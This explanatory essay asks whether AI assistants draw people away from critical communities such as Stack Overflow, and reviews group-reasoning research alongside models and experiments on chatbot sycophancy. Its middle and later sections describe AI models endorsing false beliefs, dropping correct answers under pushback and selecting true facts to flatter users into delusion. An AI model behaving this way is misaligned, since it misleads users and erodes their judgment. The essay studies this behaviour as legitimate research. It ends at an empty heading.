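# Whether AI assistants displace the communities whose criticism keeps individual judgment sharp

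## The claim, its steps and the terms it uses

An AI assistant is a conversational program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and comments on what people type. Since late 2022, people have brought these programs many of the questions, drafts and half-formed opinions they used to bring to colleagues, reviewers and members of online forums, some of whom would have disagreed with them. Kalie Mayberry warned in the Berkman Klein Center's *Will AI Degrade Online Communities?* (2023) that leaving forums for chatbots may mean "we engage increasingly only with ourselves". In 2024, Burtch, Lee and Chen wrote a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, about users who go to AI for answers instead of the communities that used to supply them.

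A stronger form of the worry concerns judgment, which here means the ability to reach correct conclusions, to match one's confidence to how often one is right (calibration), and to notice when a confident source is wrong. On this view, people keep their judgment sharp partly by belonging to adversarial communities, groups whose members routinely challenge one another's claims, though not necessarily with ill will. A forum, a review panel, or a team that critiques its own work can be such a community.

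### One flawed design, two audiences

Suppose a programmer runs an online shop on four servers. Each server keeps its own copy of the stock count and refreshes it every minute, so customers keep buying things that have already sold out. The programmer asks how to make the copies refresh faster. This is the wrong question, because two servers can still sell the same last item between refreshes, however short the interval.

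On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, one stranger might reply with code for a faster refresh. Another comments that speed isn't the problem and that the count should be kept in a single database. A third objects that locking the database at every sale will hold up sales on a busy day, and a fourth finds a bug in the first stranger's code. According to *RAG-Reflect* (2026), readers vote posts up or down and point out errors and outdated code in comments, members earn reputation points for useful answers, and the site keeps every past version of a post.

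If the programmer asks an AI assistant the same question in private, the assistant may spot the flaw, or it may give a working answer to the question as asked. *XYEval* (2026) adapts existing tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) to test for this pitfall, with a user who suggests a plausible but misleading root cause. It notes that earlier research found that language models rarely push back on false premises in a query.

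Even if the assistant does as well as the best of the strangers, the two exchanges differ. On the forum, several critics who had learned their trade in different places corrected each other as well as the asker. The assistant is one source, and asking it again mostly yields another sample from the same model. The Star's opinion piece *What happens to online discussion forums when AI is the first place people turn?* (2025) makes the same observation about emotional support. It argues that AI replies reuse a few templates with small variations, while a single forum question draws many different stories.

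The strangers also have their reputations at stake. Jeff Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow, called the site "an explicitly competitive game" in an interview with Slashdot, a technology news site, and each member's score appears beside their name. Someone who posts a bad objection can lose standing among peers, and an assistant has no such standing to lose. More importantly, the person usually believes the objection.

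Public criticism also reaches later readers. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) gives the example of a commenter who returned to an old Stack Overflow answer to warn visitors of a bug in its code, which programmers had already viewed thousands of times. A private chat leaves no such warning for others. However, the same paper cites a finding that authors and editors revise only 4.6% of answers after any comment, so much of the criticism remains below answers that nobody has fixed.

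Finally, the programmer on the forum can also criticize other people's work, and members with more than 2,000 reputation points may edit what others wrote. The programmer gets practice by finding the fault in a stranger's design and then defending the objection when the stranger replies. Someone who only asks an assistant for help gets much less of this practice.

### Five steps that can each be true or false

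The full claim runs together several claims that need different evidence.

1. Disagreement among people sharpens their judgment. Psychologists test this by giving groups the same problem with and without a dissenter and scoring the answers.
2. AI assistants draw people away from that disagreement. Here the evidence comes from forums' activity records, and from interviews with people about whom they now ask.
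3. The assistant disagrees less than people would, or less usefully. Researchers can test the models directly, or set AI-written criticism beside human criticism, as a field trial in peer review can.
4. People's judgment weakens as a result. Formal models can say when to expect this. Only experiments that score people's own accuracy and confidence can show it, and a lasting loss would take months to observe.
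5. Fewer people can then oversee AI systems. This calls for studies of professionals who check AI output, followed over time.

The second step is displacement, which means that people bring fewer questions, drafts or views to other people because they bring them to an AI assistant instead. A decline with another cause, such as a forum losing members because its moderators quit, is not displacement.

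The strong claim requires every step to be true, and some can be true without the others. If assistants criticized as well as people do, displacement might not harm the asker, though the forum would still have fewer participants. If assistants criticized badly but people kept consulting each other, the product would be flawed but the communities would be fine.

The chain ends with the oversight workforce, the people who evaluate, review, approve or monitor the work of AI systems. It includes testers who probe a model before its release, engineers who approve AI-written code, and raters whose choices help train the next model. Much of their job is noticing when fluent, confident work is wrong. The best-known hazard is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's answer without giving enough weight to contrary information.

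Automation bias is easy to confuse with the effects of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm a user's views or actions when this is not warranted. A person showing automation bias fails to catch the system's mistake, while a sycophantic system endorses a mistake the person has already made. The shop's programmer could encounter both if the assistant endorsed the mistaken idea of a faster refresh and the programmer then installed its faulty code without testing it.

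### How training on approval can favour agreement

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on sample requests paired with good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Then they commonly train it on human approval. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

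Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild taste for agreement among the raters can grow along the way. In the idealized case, training reweights every possible reply y according to its score r(y):

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × r(y))

Here β measures how strongly the training favors high-scoring responses. In an invented example, a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction by 60 to 40. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of such choices, the gap between the two responses' scores is the logarithm of 60/40, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5. Even though the raters' preferences stay the same, the endorsement rate rises from 30% to 39% at β = 1, 59% at β = 3 and 76% at β = 5.

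The same training makes the model more truthful where raters favour correction, and there is little agreement to amplify where the original model almost never endorses the false belief. Whether training raises or lowers agreement therefore has to be measured. Shapira and his co-authors wrote prompts in which a user holds a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring reply from ever larger batches raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others.

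Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in real assistants comes from this mechanism. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted agreement, such as telling a user who is right that they are right, from unwarranted agreement, and then examined three large collections of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest when agreement was warranted.

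In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. Before any approval training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Approval training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by about four points on average.

Part of the disagreement is about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two behaviours that appear at different stages of training. Every raw model they tested deferred to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B"). Giving up a correct answer when the user merely objects ("Are you sure?") was largely missing from the raw models but present in every model that had gone through later training. Even so, this doesn't show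 that the approval stage causes this second behaviour, because in one family of models the behaviour was worst after supervised fine-tuning and the approval stage reduced it.

These are mostly models of three to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants, whose developers don't publish the intermediate stages. Still, the results suggest that training on approval can amplify sycophancy without being its only source, or even its main one. This matters for the third step of the claim because, if developers' choices of training text explain much of the problem, pleasing customers doesn't inevitably make a model this agreeable, and a later model may be less so. Sycophancy already varies very widely across the 14 models, from several companies, that Bhattacharjee and her colleagues studied.

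co-authors found unwarranted agreement on anything from 0.18% to 47.88% of their test messages.

### Answers, company and criticism

A person who stops posting on a forum may lose any of three things, which people arguing about AI and communities often treat as one.

The most obvious thing these communities provide is answers. For a question about syntax, the assistant is a good substitute and usually a faster one, and nobody's judgment depends on waiting for a stranger to answer it. Communities also provide company. The Star's opinion piece is mainly about this, the reciprocity and shared experience that a program without a life of its own can't offer. Burtch's research, as TU Wien summarizes it, suggests that assistants can replace the answers without replacing the company. Activity on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT appeared, while Reddit's developer communities showed no evidence of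 decline, which the summary attributes to their social fabric.

The claim is about the loss of criticism, which is different from both of these losses. A forum could lose most of its routine questions and keep all of its worthwhile arguments. It could also stay busy and friendly while its members took their serious drafts elsewhere. We can't distinguish these cases just by counting posts.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, come a little closer, because they asked 217 people about asking, answering and commenting separately, before and after generative AI. Commenting, where much of the criticism on such sites happens, fell the most, from an average rating of 3.37 to 2.48. Asking fell from 3.78 to 3.18, and answering from 3.25 to 2.99. These ratings rely on people's recollections, and a comment may be either a thank-you or an objection. In interviews,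 some users said they went to AI for a quick start but still used the forums for debates and questions of design judgment. If that habit is common, criticism may survive better than the totals suggest.

### The case for the assistant

Defenders of AI assistants can point to problems with forums. Pang and colleagues' interviewees complained of waiting hours or days for a reply. Stack Overflow (2018) conceded, years before ChatGPT, that too many people found the site hostile or elitist, especially newcomers, women and people of color. Its post describes members who received condescending comments or unexplained downvotes. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) cites research in which rude comments discouraged novices from posting, and its own participants liked ChatGPT's answers for their politeness. Women still make up a small share of Stack Overflow's users, according to *Gender Disparities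 in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026).

Without an assistant, people the forum had already driven off would have had no critics at all, rather than four expert ones. For them, an assistant that catches one flaw in three is an improvement.

Sycophantic advice does not always harden people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a chatbot that favoured users' initial leanings still brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together.

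An assistant can also argue back when asked, but the request can make it colder. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic by default. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the sycophancy, but it also made seven of the eight worse at acknowledging what the user had reasonable grounds to feel. In a further test, two of four assistants became colder even when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. Stack Overflow called the choice between quality and kindness a false dichotomy in 2018, but developers of assistants, too, still face that choice.

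The weak point in this defence is the phrase "on request". The shop's programmer thought the design was sound and had no reason to ask for an attack on it, whereas the strangers on the forum objected without being asked. Assistants also disagree less when disagreement seems unwelcome. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, the 14 models wrongly agreed on 14.0% of messages whose writers signalled that they were open to correction, and on 34.2% of messages whose writers signalled that they were not.

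## How disagreement among people improves judgment, and when it does not

Losing other people's objections harms judgment only if those objections improve it. John Stuart Mill made the classic case that they do in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who have never had to answer an opponent don't know the grounds for even their true opinions. They can't say what is wrong with the opposing view, so they have no real reason to prefer their own. If their opinion is false, they are unlikely to find out.

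Mill also thought that hearing the other side's arguments from one's own teachers isn't enough, and that a person "must be able to hear them from persons who actually believe them". Where no such people exist, he recommended imagining them and giving them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. Psychologists have since tested how well this substitute works.

### Lazy with one's own reasons, strict with other people's

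In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for why a thoughtful person can't come up with the objections alone. According to their argumentative theory of reasoning, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them.

When people produce reasons, they look for ones that support what they already think, and they settle for the first that seems good enough. This is a sensible way to save effort in conversation, since an unconvinced listener will say so and the speaker can then look for a better reason. People are more demanding when they judge someone else's reasons, particularly if they disagree with the conclusion, because accepting a bad argument could harm them.

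A person thinking alone mostly comes up with reasons and does little to test them. The programmer whose shop kept overselling could spend an afternoon collecting reasons for a faster refresh, each good enough for someone who already wanted one. People who favour a different design would soon find the weak ones. A person can also test their own reasons, for example by deliberately considering the opposite of what they believe, but on this theory it doesn't come naturally.

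The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test, but the theory also predicts that people will reason much better in discussion than alone, at least when someone can show that an answer is right. That prediction is easier to test.

### Four cards and one rule

The usual test is the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 2 and 7, and are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must work out which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

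Most people pick E alone, or E and 2. The correct answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the K or the 2 could break it, because the rule allows a consonant to be paired with any number. People who pick the 2 are looking for a card that could fit the rule, and they overlook the 7, which could refute it.

When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) had people discuss the Wason selection task in small groups, 70% to 80% solved it, compared with the usual 10% to 20% of people working alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). *Reasoning as a social competence* uses this large difference as an opening illustration of the benefits of reasoning together.

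Groups wouldn't do this well just by adopting their best member's answer. If one person in ten can solve the task, a group of five includes a solver only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Even if one in five can solve it, the figure is 67%. Some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

Trouche and colleagues tested whether groups simply follow whoever sounds surest, first by removing confidence from the exchange. People solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, then read one printed argument from an earlier participant against their answer. In the first experiment, readers who had been wrong switched to the right answer 45% of the time, and readers who had been right never switched. In a larger online experiment, 39% of the people with the usual wrong answer changed their minds, and again nobody abandoned a right answer. Among those who were wrong,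 the more confident half switched about as often as the less confident half.

The researchers then had 87 Swiss students try a logic puzzle alone and discuss it in groups of three to five. The share who solved it rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 adopted it, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. The researchers excluded another group, which had rejected the right answer by disputing the puzzle's categories. In five groups a single person convinced everyone else.

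The same researchers gave ten-year-olds a puzzle about a stamp collector's trades, and here confidence mattered more. Of the 13 groups in which a child had the right answer, only eight adopted it, and confident children often won the argument with a wrong one.

Trouche and colleagues also cite an older experiment with easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted that member's answer. Good arguments usually outweigh confidence, but not always, even when the answer can be proved.

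### Disagreement without a proof

Many questions people take to colleagues have no answer that one person can prove to the others. Disagreement may still help by keeping the group talking until everyone has shared what they know.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each rival had four good and six bad. But each member saw only some of these points, three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each rival. Most people therefore preferred a worse candidate at first, and a group could discover the mistake only by pooling its members' information.

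When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose the best one. That rose to 26% when the members disagreed but were all wrong, and to 62% when they disagreed and one of them preferred the best candidate. Groups that began with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups, and mentioned more of the available facts.

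The benefit of a dissenter who is wrong is the more surprising result but the less secure one. It barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random because they needed particular mixtures of opinion. In the original 1985 experiment of this type, groups with conflicting preferences did no better than the others.

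### Sincere critics and appointed ones

If disagreement helps, a group that agrees could appoint someone to disagree. Psychologists call this assigned dissent, or devil's advocacy, and distinguish it from authentic dissent, which comes from someone who holds the opposing view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the two in groups of four that discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same scripted objections in every group. In some groups she simply disagreed. In the others, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the other members either didn't know her real opinion, knew she agreed with them, or knew she believed what she was arguing.

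Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that only those who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. Even the devil's advocate who believed her case didn't have this effect, although she differed from the authentic dissenter only in having been asked to argue it. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

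In her earlier experiment, on compensation for an injury, a devil's advocate seemed to entrench people. Participants who faced one wrote down less balanced thoughts, with more in defence of their original position, than participants who faced an authentic dissenter.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) divided 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to seek mainly information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

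Neither of these comparisons scored decisions as right or wrong, and a longer list of ideas or a more balanced search may or may not lead to a better decision. Other evidence favours devil's advocates. A 1990 review cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that people exposed to one made better judgments than people who weren't. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less inclined to persist with losing investments when they combined real differences of opinion with a devil's advocate. Assigned dissent, including from an AI told to disagree, seems less effective than real dissent but better than unanimity in at least some settings.

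### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors argue for years about articles they care about, whereas laboratory groups meet once, usually as strangers, and have little at stake. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, studied more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much the editor had written in articles about American conservatism and liberalism, and graded each article's quality with software. They called a team "polarized" if its members were politically far apart.

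More polarized teams tended to have better articles. In the 2017 preprint of *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, a one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for other subjects. But teams typically differed by much less than one unit, as the average score was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.048. A rise of one standard deviation increased the odds by about 15% for political articles (19^0.048 ≈ 1.15) and by about 3% for the others.

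The mixed teams debated more, and less abusively, on the pages where editors discuss each article. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as its neutrality policy. When a lone editor challenged a like-minded group, the conflict was more bitter and often ended in a ban. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise treats the political divisions among Serbian editors as a strength.

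Shi and colleagues caution that editors chose their own teams, so the people willing to work with opponents may already have been better editors. The study also measured the quality of articles rather than the judgment of the people who edited them, and an editor could help produce a balanced article without changing their own opinions.

### When groups make people worse

Discussion can do harm when a group's members already agree, because they tend to come away with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Psychologists call this group polarization. (The polarized Wikipedia teams were different, because their members disagreed.) In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie described having residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate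 groups. They reported that the Boulder residents became more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in the opinions they gave anonymously afterwards.

The argumentative theory offers an explanation for this. When everyone argues for the same side, nobody has a motive to examine the reasons given, so members leave with more reasons but not better ones. A forum can therefore be busy and argumentative towards outsiders without being an adversarial community for its own members. Mill himself thought that free debate often made partisans more entrenched, and that calmer bystanders gained more from it. On a public forum, those bystanders are the many people who read an argument without joining in.

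Disagreement also doesn't help a group if people keep it to themselves. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people with less power go along with the majority in public while disagreeing in private. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment in which people failed to speak up when they alone had the right answer but weren't very sure of it. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview, Nemeth argues that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, so a single challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to speak.

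Groups made better choices when members shared information first and kept their opinions until the end, according to research by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt summarized in strategy+business. Online forums often reverse this order, showing newcomers votes and a top-ranked answer before they have written anything.

Disagreement can also be unpleasant. Wikipedia editors told Shi and colleagues that they disliked having to convince stubborn opponents of things they considered obvious, and Stack Overflow's hostility to newcomers shows that newcomers may be the first to leave. When De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of work teams, they found that teams with more conflict performed worse on average, even when the conflict was about the work itself. Struggling teams may argue more, so this doesn't prove that arguing hurt them, but it is evidence against a general rule that more disagreement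 is better.

### Judging alone afterwards

Most of this evidence concerns what groups produce while they are together. The claim about AI assistants also assumes that regular exposure to criticism makes a person better at judging alone. A group can reach the right answer because one member knows it, without the others learning anything they could use later.

Some experiments did test people alone after the discussion. The Swiss students each tried two new puzzles of the same kind, and 39% solved both. Only 22% had solved the original puzzle on their own beforehand, so the students had evidently kept some of the understanding.

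*Teams Make You Smarter* (Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues, 2010) tested more directly whether people reason better alone after working in a team. Students bid for cards in a version of the Wason task, either alone or in teams of two, and earned money for holding the right pair. After ten rounds of bidding, everyone solved new versions alone. Among students who had failed the task at the outset, those from teams solved 56% of the new problems and those who had bid alone solved 28%. In a separate experiment with 30 rounds, the difference was too small to be statistically significant (52% against 43%), perhaps because the solo bidders had had time to learn from their earnings. The published version of the paper reports benefits up to five weeks later.

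This is evidence that thinking with others can improve later individual reasoning, but it is not enough to establish the claim, because the partners were cooperating rather than criticizing each other and the later problems followed the same logical rule as the earlier ones. Group discussion was not essential either. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) found that people learned the Wason task as well from competitive auctions as from ordinary group discussion, partly because they could see from their payoffs when they were wrong.

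A good explanation can teach as well as group discussion. Trouche and colleagues had an experimenter explain some of the puzzles to the ten-year-olds, who then solved 55% to 57% of new ones alone. After group discussion, children solved 23% to 39%, mainly because many groups never found the answer. Children who had come across the right answer in their group did about as well as those who had heard the explanation. So for problems with known answers, an AI assistant that explains them correctly might teach people as much as their peers would.

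Peers may help more on open questions, where no one can supply the answer and a person has to learn how far to trust a confident argument. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to months of regular criticism or to none, then test everyone alone on unfamiliar problems and score both accuracy and calibration. They would also need to follow people after the criticism stopped, because someone who learned to look for evidence that could refute a rule might keep the habit for life or lose it within a year of having nobody to argue with.

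## What formal models say about relying on one source

Many people with nobody to argue with now get evidence from an AI assistant. In formal models, even a perfectly rational person can become sure of something false when the assistant picks evidence to suit what that person already thinks.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a user trying to work out a pattern in the world. The user tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, hoping to get more evidence. An unbiased source ignores the hypothesis and draws an example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic source draws one from the world as it would be if the user were right. The user doesn't know about this bias and treats every example as unbiased.

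The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

new belief in h ∝ old belief in h × probability of the evidence if h is true

Suppose the user has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and wants to know what rule produces such triples. The user thinks "even numbers rising by 2" and "even numbers" are equally likely. The first rule fits, say, 10 triples, and the second fits 1,000, including those 10. The broader rule is true, but the user happens to suggest the narrower one, and the sycophantic source replies with 8-10-12. This triple had a 1 in 10 chance under the narrower rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broader one. The odds move from 1:1 to 100:1 in favor of the narrower rule, so the user is now 99% sure of it, even though it is false.

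The user's only mistake was about how the source had chosen the triple 8-10-12. The source gave accurate information, since the triple does obey the true rule, and the user showed no bias towards their own opinion.

Users who suggest the broader rule do better. The source then picks from all 1,000 triples, and 99 times in 100 it shows one that doesn't rise by 2, which eliminates the narrower rule. If half the users suggest each rule, their average belief in the false one after a single reply is

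0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × (0.01 × 99%) ≈ 50%

which is where it started. With an unbiased source, everyone sees a triple from the full 1,000, and average belief in the false rule drops to about 1%.

The same thing happens with any set of hypotheses. Write p(h) for the user's belief in hypothesis h. The user states some hypothesis h* with probability p(h*), and the source then shows evidence d with probability p(d | h*). Over many users, d turns up with probability p(d) = Σ p(d | h*) p(h*), adding over all the hypotheses. A rational user expects to see d exactly this often, so the same sum is the denominator in Bayes' rule, and it cancels when we average over all the evidence users might see:

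average new belief in h = Σ [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] × p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

On average, then, users' beliefs get no closer to the truth, however long the conversations go on, but individual users still grow more certain. A user who again suggests the narrower rule gets another triple that fits it, and the odds rise to 10,000:1. In the example, about half the users end up nearly certain of the true rule and half nearly certain of a false one, depending mostly on which rule they happened to suggest first.

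This result assumes that users name each hypothesis in proportion to their confidence in it, so that someone who is 60% sure of a rule names it 60% of the time. Real people may always name the rule they think most likely. Then, if everyone in a group leaned 60:40 towards the false rule, they would all name it, and the sycophantic source would push the whole group further from the truth.

### A guessing game with GPT-5.1

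To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and gave them a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind it by talking to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them a new triple. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for each of the five groups.

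| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random triples of even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Showed triples that obeyed the true rule but broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% |
| Showed triples that obeyed both the true rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
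| Ran the game in its default manner | 5.9% |

Evidence chosen without regard to the participant's view worked about twice as well as deliberate contradiction. One possible reason is that a contradicting source still chooses its evidence based on the participant's guess. If the guess is "rising by 2", for example, the chatbot might show 2-8-14. This refutes the guess, but it could suggest another wrong rule, "rising in equal steps". A random triple such as 30-4-18 would refute both rules.

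If this holds more widely, an assistant told to attack whatever the user says is a poor substitute for a forum. The strangers who answered the programmer whose shop was overselling would have described problems from their own servers, whatever the programmer believed. Some of what they said would have contradicted the programmer, but they wouldn't have chosen it for that reason.

The random group's lead is the most solid result in the experiment, although Batista and Griffiths hadn't preregistered a prediction about it. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Participants who saw contradicting triples did not find the rule significantly more often than those who saw confirming ones. Participants who used the default chatbot did worse than those who saw contradicting triples, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

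Batista and Griffiths also concluded that the default chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one, but they counted any difference under about 12 percentage points as equivalent. The gap between the default and contradicting groups was smaller than that.

The random group also had a higher dropout rate, with 16.1% never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming triples. The people who gave up may have been the ones who were stuck. This probably doesn't explain the result, because even if a sixth of the random group had left without finding the rule, its success rate would have been about 25%.

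Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average among people who saw confirming triples and by 5.4 points among those who used the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points among those who saw contradicting triples and by 56.8 points among those who saw random ones. Since at least 70% of every group ended with a wrong answer, losing confidence was usually the right response. The typical participant spent less than six minutes on the game and had nothing at stake, so it is unclear how well these results apply to a business plan or a political opinion that someone cares about.

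### True statements can still mislead

Some people come out of long chatbot conversations dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of this phenomenon, known as "delusional spiraling". In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether it could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

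Their simulated user starts at 50:50 on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks it at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if the claim is false.
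4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Each reply multiplied or divided the user's odds by 1.5, so a user who started at 50% passed 99% once the replies favouring one side outnumbered those favouring the other by twelve.

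This almost never happened for the false answer with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with an entirely sycophantic one. Even a 10% share of sycophantic replies raised the rate significantly. Made-up evidence alone didn't explain the increase, because a chatbot that fabricated claims at random misled fewer users than one that fabricated them to please the user.

Preventing the chatbot from saying anything false reduced the spirals but didn't end them, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. When the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can choose between two facts, and at least one of them favours the false view 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). As long as the user keeps stating that view, most of the facts they hear will support it.

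Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who has been warned about sycophancy. This user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and tries to infer from the conversation how often it is being sycophantic. Warned users spiralled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range the rate fell, because constant agreement is easy to notice.

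Combining warnings to users with a truthful chatbot also left some risk, and spirals were significantly more common once a fifth of the replies were sycophantic. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that made things up did, probably because selected facts are harder to recognize as flattery. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two people in the documented cases, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

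A warned user who correctly concludes that the chatbot is nearly always sycophantic avoids the delusion but learns almost nothing, so their belief stays close to 50:50. They still need a better source to find the truth.

Evidence from real conversations is partly consistent with these models. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which users had expressed delusions. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other matched the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Because all the logs involved delusions, they can't show how often a normal user is at risk.

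The fixed rate of sycophancy is also a simplification. Chandra and colleagues used 50% to 70% as a rough estimate for leading models, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT-5 was much less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and pushed back more. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later model that also accounts for how genuine a user's sources are. In that model, sycophantic feedback entrenches the user's first impression only above a critical threshold.

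People can have the same effect as machines. Chandra and colleagues point out that flattering subordinates can do this to a powerful boss, and that teenage friends can deepen each other's anxiety by agreeing with every worry. On this account, the danger comes from relying on one agreeable source, so a person with only one friend to consult could be as exposed as someone with only a chatbot.

### Why several critics beat one

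Asking several people helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, because different mistakes partly cancel out. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

If every pair of advisers has the same correlation r between their errors, the smaller number is easy to calculate. Here r is 0 when the advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. Suppose each adviser's estimate has an error variance of v. The average of n estimates then has a variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas the average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives

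m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five advisers are worth about 3.6 independent ones at r = 0.1, but only 1.2 at r = 0.8. Adding more advisers can't raise m above 1/r, so at r = 0.8 even a thousand are worth fewer than 1.25 independent ones.

Human critics aren't independent either. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people's predictions became more alike when they could see each other's, which could make the crowd less accurate. A forum that shows everyone the current votes probably raises r in the same way.

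The formula also leaves out how good the advisers are. If five people judge independently and each is right 65% of the time, their majority is right about 76% of the time. A single adviser who is right 92% of the time does better. So a person who replaces a mediocre forum with an excellent assistant may get more correct answers despite relying on one source.

### Whether several AIs make a crowd

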